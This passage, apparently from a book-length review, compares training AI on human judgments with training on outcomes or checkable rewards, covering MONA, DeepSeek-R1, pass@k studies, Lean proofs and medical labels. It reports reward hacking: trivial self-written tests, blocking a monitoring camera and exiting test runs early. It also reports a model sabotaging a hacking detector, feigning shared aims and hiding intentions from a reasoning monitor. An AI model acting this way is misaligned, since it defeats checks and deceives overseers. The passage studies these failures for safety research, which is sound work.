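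Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people, who chose what to ask and received answers that the assistants had generated beforehand.

| Result with human customers | Trained on ratings given at once | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
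| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, customers were about equally satisfied with both assistants, even though one gave much worse advice. No amount of feedback collected at that point would have revealed the difference.

People were involved only in testing the finished assistants. During training, a language model played both the customer and the rater, so the experiment doesn't show how human raters would use hindsight. The tasks were also simple, with results that depended on a single fact, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events would need more elaborate simulations. They also didn't test whether hindsight would improve the ratings of good advice that customers at first distrust, which is what Silver and Sutton care about. In principle it should, since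 the rater would see that the odd recommendation worked out.

### Rewarding each step by a forecast

Judging results afterwards helps only if the results are what they appear to be. A system that can influence how people measure a result might learn to improve the measurement instead of the result. In *MONA* (short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method that removes the reward for doing this over several steps. The system is trained to maximise only short-term reward, and an overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, provides the foresight.

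In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action $a_i$ at step $i$ that maximises the expected reward from that step to the last step, $T$:

$$\max_{a_i}\; E\left[r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\right]$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after the first term with a forecast:

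$$\max_{a_i}\; \left[r^I_i + r^A_i\right]$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the reward for the immediate result, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose a trick takes two steps. The first has a reward of −0.01 and achieves nothing by itself, but it makes an undeserved reward of 1 available at the second. With $\gamma = 1$, ordinary training credits the first step with 0.99. With MONA, the first step gets −0.01 plus whatever the overseer thinks it is worth. The overseer can prevent the trick without recognising it, because training won't reinforce the first step as long as they see no merit in it.

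### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the full range of cases. The program's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers instructed it to program badly at first so that training had room to improve it.

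After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model had learned to make its own tests trivial. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. This program was also eight characters shorter than one that sorted the list, which avoided a penalty of 0.016. Later, the model often repeated a single test and wrote a program that always gave the same answer.

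The MONA version received the same rewards, but the program's score did not count towards the choice of tests. This version kept writing varied tests and solved the sorting problem properly. Its measured reward was lower than the ordinary system's, but it did better on tests the researchers kept aside. They repeated the comparison ten times with different random starts.

The second experiment uses a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors it and the attempt ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then put both boxes into the hole. If the intended route takes 10 moves and the trick takes 25, the trick earns $2 - 0.25 = 1.75$ instead of $1 - 0.10 = 0.90$.

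With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of attempts and did the intended task in 7.7 percent. With MONA, it never blocked the camera and did the intended task in 99.9 percent. Farquhar and colleagues also started one version with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed that behavior. So MONA can keep an agent from discovering a trick and can also stop rewarding one that the agent already uses.

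However, the overseer in this experiment was unrealistically good. The researchers first computed the best way to do the intended task and then used that solution to score every move. When they added random errors to the scores, the agent did the intended task less reliably. Letting it look a few moves ahead partly offset this, but when it looked too far ahead, it used the trick again.

### A discovery or an error in the reward

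MONA can still improve on human performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer correctly estimates how well an expert would do after each possible action, a system that always picks the action with the highest estimate does at least as well as the expert. But the overseer has to see why a step is useful, and this rules out some of the best strategies. Farquhar and colleagues think that a program trained with MONA could hardly have learned to play Move 37, since people did not foresee what the move would achieve.

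Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback because a system that gets a high score with a strategy nobody understands may have found something people had missed, or it may have reached an unfamiliar situation in which the reward is wrong. They argue that we can't assume people will notice when this happens, or be able to tell which of the two it is. The onlookers in Seoul could trust the result of Move 37 because the rules of Go define winning completely. If a company's trading system reports unusually high profits by a method its staff can't follow, they have less reason to trust the result, because the system may have found a good investment or a way to hide its losses.

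How much this matters depends on how common each case is. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 unfamiliar strategies, two are real discoveries, eight exploit an error in the reward, and all ten get equally high scores. Adopting all ten means adopting four exploits for every discovery, which is worthwhile only if the average discovery does more than four times as much good as the average exploit does harm. In Go, the reward has no errors, so trusting high scores works well. Outside games, designers rarely know these proportions, and a more capable learner is likely to find more discoveries and more exploits.

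### An overseer that has to learn

MONA's results in the grid depended on an overseer that already had the correct answer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with one that had to learn from examples. One statistical model estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, and another estimated how likely it was to lead to blocking the camera. The agent's reward was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task in only 11.9 percent of attempts, compared with 99.9 percent under the perfect overseer.

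This is weak evidence that a learned overseer keeps a system safe. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most versions only once. The figures for the perfect overseer come from the original team's published data, because Heath did not repeat that training in full. With more training, the agent might learn the task or learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes.

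Heath's overseer also had examples of cheating, which a real overseer might lack. An overseer needs them to estimate how likely an action is to lead to cheating, and somebody has to recognise them first. MONA is meant for cases in which nobody knows what the cheating looks like.

### When to wait for the result

The shopping assistant and the test-writing model show why neither remedy can replace the other. A rater who judged the ten identical tests by whether the finished program passed them would give them full marks. Farquhar and colleagues therefore object that judging results afterwards can bring back the kind of reward hacking that MONA prevents. But MONA doesn't stop a system from flattering its rater in a single answer. The system still gains by convincing the overseer that a step is useful, and asking the system to explain its reasons may make the overseer easier to convince. Farquhar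 and colleagues suggest combining MONA with scalable oversight, which helps raters judge individual steps.

There are also options in between. An overseer can ask how they would finish the task after a given step, or predict how well the system would finish it. They can commission a research team or open a prediction market, in which people bet on the result. They can also run the rest of the plan in a simulator, or wait for the real outcome. Farquhar and colleagues expect the options later in this list to allow more surprising strategies but also more reward hacking. A simulator at least prevents a system from gaining from anything the simulator leaves out. The shopping assistant, for example, could not fake a good result because nothing it told the customer could change the simulated television. An assistant that could edit the product page or write the reviews might be able to.

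Judging results afterwards is the better choice when results come quickly, mistakes are easy to undo, and the system can't affect how people measure success. It is especially useful when people are poor at forecasting a result but good at recognising one, as with the television. Teachers who judged by results would approve the Spanish tutor's strange but effective course, but they would also approve drilling stolen exam answers if they saw only the marks.

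Judging plans in advance is better when the system produces some of the evidence about its own work, such as tests, accounts or safety records, or when even one hidden failure would be unacceptable. It works only if the overseer can understand each step and no single step can do unacceptable harm. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception for safety requirements where even rare, disguised failures would be intolerable.

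An overseer's foresight can also improve. A professional overseeing a new Go program today might well approve of a shoulder hit on the fifth line, because professionals have learned the value of such moves from programs trained on wins. But foresight can improve this way only after somebody has trained a system on outcomes, preferably in a domain like Go, where a bad strategy leads to nothing worse than a lost game.

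## Language models trained on answers a computer can check

A program can check a language model's answers to some kinds of problems. In mathematics, it can compare the model's final answer with the known one. In programming, it can run the model's code against a set of tests. These checks aren't affected by flattery, which can sway human raters. Training with rewards based on these checks, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has become one of the main ways to improve a language model's reasoning. It removes the need for human ratings, and sometimes for human worked solutions, in a part of training that previously used both.

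### Comparing each answer with the rest of its group

The method that DeepSeek used compares a model's answers with one another. For each question the model writes a group of answers, a program gives each one a reward $r_i$, and training works out how far each reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

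Training makes every piece of text in that answer more probable if $A_i$, called the advantage, is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the program gives 1 to the four that are right and 0 to the rest. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$ and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

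The program checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess at the end of a muddled argument gets the same 1.73 as a sound derivation.

Two further terms keep the model from changing too fast. One limits how much a single update can alter an answer's probability, and the other penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. This penalty resembles the human anchor in Diplomacy and driving, but DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still end up far from where it began.

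### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1*, which first appeared in January 2025 and then in *Nature* that September, describes training R1-Zero without the usual imitation of worked solutions. The researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. They also argue that the solutions people write often omit useful parts of the work, such as checking a result or going back to try something else.

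R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 percent. The model's answers grew much longer, and words that suggest self-correction, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training but surged after about 8,000 of the 10,400 steps. Nobody gave the model worked examples of self-correction during this training.

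It had probably been trained on plenty of them, though. The base model had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this training enabled the base model to produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. An untrained network, made up of random numbers, would have gotten all 16 answers wrong every time.

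People also chose the problems the model trained on. DeepSeek's collection for this kind of training included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming competition problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The team left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check automatically.

### What people put back

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning, its text was hard to read, and it followed instructions poorly. To make R1, the public version, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first trained it to imitate several thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. The reasoning in these examples came from R1-Zero's correct answers, and people contributed mostly the style. They rewrote some of the examples, another DeepSeek model rewrote more in the same manner, and people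 checked the results.

The table shows R1's results at its later training stages. CNMO is a Chinese national mathematics competition, and the last two columns come from tests of instruction-following and of general chat.

| Model | AIME | CNMO | Instructions | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after imitating the rewritten examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
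| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After imitating about 800,000 varied examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero would have made a poor assistant, but it still outscores the final model, R1, by nine points on CNMO and by four on a set of graduate-level science questions. R1 is slightly ahead on AIME. These results fit DeepSeek's suspicion that human patterns take away some ability. They can't confirm it, because R1 also trained on writing, conversation and safety, any of which could have lowered those two scores.

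To improve readability, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, and tested its effect on a smaller model. Without this reward, the model mixed languages more and more during training. The reward kept the language consistent and mathematics scores held up, but coding scores fell slightly.

DeepSeek used a learned reward model for writing and general helpfulness, where no program can check the answer. The team saw the reward from this model rise while performance on programming problems fell, which is reward hacking. They therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

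### Models that write their own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a model invent its own questions as well as answer them. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out one of the three from the others, for example the input from the program and its output. The computer checks its answer by running the code.

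The model also receives a reward for posing useful problems, which is highest for those it can solve but rarely does. If its success rate on a problem is $\hat{p}$, the reward for posing it is $1 - \hat{p}$, or zero if it never succeeds. The reward is 0.9 for a problem that it solves in one attempt out of ten, and 0.5 for one that it solves in half its attempts.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained without any problems supplied by people gained about 15 points on average across mathematics tests and 5 points on coding tests, even though it practiced only on code. Worryingly, a Llama model trained in the same way wrote, in the middle of its reasoning, that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. This is weak evidence that the model has any such goal, but a reward that checks only outputs does not penalize such sentences.

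Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, applied self-play to ordinary instructions. A single model alternates between a Challenger, which writes requests, and a Solver, which answers them. The Solver's reward comes from a learned model of preferences, so it isn't checkable, and the Challenger gets a higher reward when the Solver does badly. The researchers measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original 3-billion-parameter model. They counted ties separately, so the original would beat itself a third of the time. The model trained by self-play won 40.6 percent of comparisons, about the same as the 40.9 percent for a model trained on an existing set of instructions. Adding self-play after that training raised the figure to 43.1 percent.

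In some runs the game produced nonsense. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code wasn't called for. The Challenger drifted towards extravagant requests, such as one for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. Kuba and colleagues stabilised the training by having a frozen copy of the original model score each exchange for clarity and usefulness.

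One experiment shows how much this kind of training depends on the check. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write claims that a document doesn't support and another to detect them. The writer was rewarded when the detector missed its false claims, but it soon learned to write true ones, since that was the easiest way to escape detection. The researchers then required each claim to leave out the known correct answer or to name something absent from the document. The writer met these conditions with empty replies and refusals, which said nothing false, so the researchers penalized those too. After these changes, the detector improved until it matched some much larger models. But part of the check relied on an existing set of questions and answers, so the human input had moved from the problems to the check.

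### One attempt or many

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6 to 77.9 percent could have two explanations. Training may have given the model new ways of solving problems. Or the base model may already have been able to solve most of these problems occasionally, and training made it succeed more often.

Researchers try to tell these apart by giving a model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

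$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The score for one attempt shows how reliable the model is. The score for a few hundred attempts is meant to show which problems are within its range at all. In this invented example, training improves one score and damages the other:

| | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 256 attempts, before | 256 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 30% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
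| Problem B | 2% | 0.05% | 99.4% | 12% |
| Average | 16% | 45% | 99.7% | 56% |

A user who asks once is much better off with the trained model. But that model has almost lost the ability to solve problem B, which the original model would almost certainly have solved in 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on checkable rewards, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

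Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The result held for code, where a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by chance. The researchers also read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest mathematics questions. In one set of 25 that the base model seldom solved, it had produced at least one valid argument for 24. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' reasoning, which suggests they could have written it themselves.

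Imitating a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve. In Yue and colleagues' view, the model learned something new from the stronger one, while the checkable reward only selected among solutions it could already produce. They suggest that reinforcement learning may explore too little of the enormous space of possible texts, or that models need to interact with an environment over many turns to have new experiences.

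### What the replies found

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but interpret it differently. They attribute it to continued training on problems the model can already solve. When $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, rises slightly, pass@$k$ rises by about $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. With 256 attempts, this multiplier is about 198 when $p = 0.001$ and practically zero when $p = 1/8$. Once a model has solved a problem in one of eight practice attempts, more training on it can hardly improve the 256-attempt score, but it still narrows the model's range of answers.

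In the researchers' own run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the last three quarters of training did almost nothing except narrow the range of problems the model could solve. On two difficult benchmarks, accuracy on a single attempt was 37.3 percent after five passes through the training problems and 37.7 percent after 20. Over the same period, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

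Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, although a larger number of other problems went the opposite way. An average would have hidden these gains. When they trained only on problems where all eight practice answers were wrong, the 256-attempt score rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. (The group-average method would learn nothing from such problems, so they penalised the wrong answers directly, which leaves more probability for alternatives.) They then built a method that concentrates on rarely solved problems:

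| Training | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| Group-average method | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Concentrating on rarely solved problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The ten-point gain on AIME means only three more problems solved, because the exam has 30. Together with the tracking of individual problems, it is still decent evidence that the narrowing comes from how people usually run this training and isn't inevitable.

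Adding a little teaching to reinforcement learning helps more. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they identified the problems at the edge of a model's range, had the model imitate a teacher's worked solutions to just 20 of them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, the 256-attempt score rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. But Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a teacher widens a model's range, so this result doesn't show that a checkable reward alone can widen it. The result fits better with AlphaStar, where human games gave reinforcement learning some successes to build on.

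In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for both sets of findings. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits common in its first training data and others rare, then rewarded it for correct answers. Practising on the common digits narrowed what the network could get right given many attempts. Practising on the rare ones widened it at first, but after long training the network began to forget the common ones. A network that started from random numbers showed no narrowing. In language models, they likewise found that hard problems extended a model's range the most, but that prolonged practice on them made the model worse at easy ones. Whether the range grows or shrinks overall then depends on how much the model could already do, because it has more to forget in a familiar field than in an unfamiliar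 one.

This gives some support to the idea that early human examples hold a system back. However, a language model can't start by guessing at random, as a network that identifies digits can. Random guesses at digits are right one time in ten, so that network can learn from reward immediately.

### Whether the test can settle it

Studies of models' internal activity have not resolved the dispute so far. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as new. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning errors from a model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at all 13 stages of training examined, and Bangera and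 Gupta conclude that the model had the knowledge before this training. Yet the model's 256-attempt score rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent, which Yue and colleagues would count as a wider range of solvable problems.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as new. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a model gets each step right 70 percent of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,250 attempts, so 256 attempts will usually all fail. If practice on simpler problems raises its accuracy to 95 percent per step, it solves the problem 36 percent of the time. The model could already do each step, but before the practice it almost never got all 20 right in one attempt. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on checkable rewards creates abilities in this way, by improving simple parts until the model can chain them together. According to *When Is Compositional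 Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), there is better evidence that models learn to combine existing skills than that they learn completely new ones.

AlphaGo's Move 37 would probably not count as new under the many-attempts test. The network trained on human games gave the move a probability of 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 samples from that network would have had a 63 percent chance of including it. By the strictest standard, reinforcement learning only made an existing move more frequent, although people at the match in Seoul saw it as new. Dharna and colleagues cite games like this one as evidence that systems trained on rewards can create knowledge and don't merely reproduce known play more efficiently. One move is far shorter than a proof, but in both cases the useful achievement may be finding out which of many improbable options is good.

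The experiments above used fairly small models and mostly short training on standard problems. In that setting, Yue and colleagues seem to be right that the usual procedure mainly makes existing solutions more frequent. But they go too far in treating the base model as an upper bound, since in later experiments training enabled models to solve problems that had been out of reach. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, takes a similar view, that such training strengthens what a model already does well and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities.

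### Proofs that a computer checks

DeepSeek excluded proofs because it had no reliable way to check them. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, provides one. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program accepts it only if each step follows from the rules.

AlphaProof, the DeepMind program that Silver and Sutton use as an example, combines Lean with a method much like AlphaZero's. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A network first learned from text, code and existing formal proofs. Another language model translated problems written by people into about 80 million formal statements. For each statement, the network suggests next steps, a search explores them, and Lean checks whether the result is a proof or a disproof. Training then makes the network more likely to suggest the steps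 that succeeded. A bad translation does little harm because it is still a well-defined problem with an exact test. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof first generates many variations of the problem and trains on them.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem of the competition. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard. It took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants have four and a half hours to solve three.

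On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's language model. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

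At 50 lines to a page, the proof would fill 340,000 pages, so nobody could have approved it step by step. People only had to confirm that the statement being proved was the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean checked the proof. Because that check is exact, it leaves little of the doubt that a trading system's unexplained profits would raise.

AlphaProof and Claude both started from human writing, and it did not limit them to what people had already proved. This is evidence against the premise that human examples limit what a system can achieve, at least when the system goes on to learn or search with an exact test. The Riemann proof also depended on Alpöge's guidance, so we can't tell from it how much checkable rewards contributed, and it isn't evidence that leaving people out works better.

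### Passing the tests without doing the work

Software tests are a much weaker check than Lean. They try a program on only some inputs, and a model that can edit files or stop the test run may be able to pass them without solving the problem.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined what else a model learns when it cheats in this way. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing tricks for beating tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable. One trick was to end the program early with a code that signals success, so that the testing software recorded a pass. The model learned to use such tricks, and at the same point in training its behaviour got worse on every measure of misconduct the researchers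 had prepared, although the training tasks didn't reward those other kinds of misconduct.

In one test, the researchers asked the model to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 percent of attempts. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning showed that it was pretending to share the developers' aims in about half of its responses.

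Ordinary training on human ratings repaired only part of the damage. The model then behaved well in conversations like the rated ones, which hid the problem there, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

Three other measures worked better. Developers can stop the cheating by closing the loopholes or penalising tricks they detect. They can make the safety training more varied, so that it includes tasks with tools as well as conversation. They can also tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. When the researchers added a line saying this to the instructions, the model still cheated in more than 99 percent of attempts, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. A likely explanation is that human writing links cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that learns to break the rules also becomes more like a character who breaks rules. This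 would not happen when the instructions allow the trick, because using it no longer breaks a rule.

The researchers deliberately made cheating likely by teaching the model the tricks and choosing vulnerable tasks, so their figures are not estimates of how often cheating happens in ordinary training. The results do show that a faulty checkable reward can do harm well outside the tasks where it applies, unlike in the boat race, where the agent's bad habit stayed within the game.

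### Reasoning that people can't follow

Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the best ways to catch such cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a weaker model, GPT-4o, to monitor a stronger one during training on programming tasks. The stronger model's reasoning often included explicit plans to get round the tests. GPT-4o caught 95 percent of the main kinds of cheating when it had access to this reasoning, compared with 60 percent when it had only the model's actions.

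OpenAI's researchers tried penalising a model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. Under strong penalties, the model kept cheating but learned to leave its intentions out of the text, so the monitor no longer detected the cheating. The researchers recommend not penalising the reasoning in this way, even if the model performs somewhat worse as a result, so that it remains useful for finding faults.

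Reasoning can also become obscure, because a reward for the final answer doesn't depend on whether anyone can read what comes before it. R1-Zero's mixture of languages is a mild case. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports stranger text in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" in ways that have no ordinary meaning. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language can easily prevent the milder problem, but a model can still write fluent English that leaves out the reason for what it does.

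## Medical diagnosis: learning from doctors' labels or from patient outcomes

No program can check a diagnosis the way Lean checks a proof, so developers of a diagnostic system must decide what counts as the correct answer for each patient. They can use expert labels, which record what doctors concluded, or outcome labels, which record what happened to the patient. Most of these systems learn to predict a label and do not try out actions on patients, but the choice of label shapes what they learn much as a reward would.

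With enough examples, a network's prediction approaches the average label for patients who look alike in the data. Suppose a pattern of damage causes severe pain in 70 percent of the knees that have it, but 90 percent of radiologists grade it as mild. A network trained on the grades will call the damage mild, and more graded X-rays will not change that. A network trained on patients' pain can learn the 70 percent rate of severe pain. Outcome labels are most useful where doctors share the same error, because scattered mistakes, such as those radiologists make when tired, would largely cancel out, as the blunders of weak chess players did.

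### Knee pain that the usual grades miss

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joint, on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from factors outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the grades miss.

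Slides published by the National Academies describe a network that Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee. They tested it on 1,295 patients who were not in the training data. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same network prediction, so the grades explained 9 percent of the gap and the network's predictions explained 43 percent.

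The network used only the X-ray, so much of the unexplained pain probably does come from the knee. It also predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group, so it is unlikely to have merely learned to recognise a patient's race. When the researchers removed Black patients from the training data, the network explained much less of the gap, though still more than twice as much as the grades. A system trained on the right label can therefore still miss problems in patients who are rare in its training data.

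This label also came from people, but from patients rather than experts. A patient with a sore knee, like the person who eats the cake in Silver and Sutton's example, reports a result that nobody else can observe directly. Such reports are harder to get than expert labels. According to the National Academies slides, every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's reading, but X-rays matched with patients' reports of pain are much rarer.

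The network still predicted any one person's pain poorly. It explained 16 percent of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10 percent for the grades. The researchers could not tell which features it relied on, and they did not test whether surgery would help the additional patients it identified.

### Heart attacks among patients nobody tested

Emergency doctors have to decide whether a patient with chest pain or nausea needs a test for a blocked heart artery. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) examined 246,265 visits to a large American hospital. Doctors ordered such a test in 2.9 percent of them. The researchers trained a model on information available at the start of each visit to predict whether a test would lead to treatment for a blockage.

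The researchers used the model to show that doctors tested many people who were unlikely to benefit. Among tested patients whose data was not used to train the model, 1 percent of the tenth with the lowest predicted risk needed treatment, compared with 55 percent of the tenth with the highest. The researchers estimated that 62 percent of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common limit for what is worth paying. The average for all tests was $89,714, so the testing would have looked like good value judged by the average alone.

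It is harder to show that doctors tested too few high-risk patients, because nobody knows what an untested patient's result would have been. The model learned from patients whom doctors had chosen to test, so it estimated

$$P(\text{blockage} \mid \text{records, tested})$$

and this can be far too high for everyone else. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records, but doctors also see their electrocardiograms (ECGs), which measure the heart's electrical activity. They test the 40 whose ECGs look worrying, and 20 of them have a blockage. The model learns a risk of 50 percent and predicts 30 blockages among the 60 untested patients, when there may be only three.

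In the hospital's data, the model's predictions, taken at face value, implied that testing the untested high-risk patients would find 2,738 blockages, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same part of the data. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5 percent of those patients, so the doctors had been using good information that the model lacked.

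The researchers therefore used the model only to pick out patients who might have been at risk, and then checked what happened to them. Among the untested patients with the highest predicted risk, 15.6 percent had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days, compared with 1.1 percent of all untested patients. Clinical guidelines call for considering a test when the risk is about 2 percent. The doctors had evidently missed some patients who were in danger.

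Frailty cannot explain all of the missed tests. Doctors who recognised the danger but thought a patient too frail for treatment would normally still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap, harmless and useful for choosing other care. But among untested high-risk patients who had not received an ECG, 4.3 percent had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days.

The best evidence that more testing would have helped comes from comparing hospital shifts, some of which tested more than others. Across all patients, arriving during a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to survival. But among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the lowest-testing shifts. Patients were not randomly assigned to shifts, but those on different shifts were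 similar in age, sex, income and most other respects.

The number of missing tests is much less certain. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that the hospital should have added between 15.6 and 99.5 percent of the number it performed, depending on how they define a worthwhile test. They also found both too much and too little testing in national data on 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients.

Part of the explanation seems to be that doctors consider too few variables. A simple statistical model predicted their decisions best when it used 49 variables, but predicted the test results best with 224. Doctors weighed the 49 fairly well, though they gave too much importance to obvious signs such as chest pain. A system trained to imitate these doctors would probably learn to rely on the same few variables.

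### Asthma, pneumonia and intensive care

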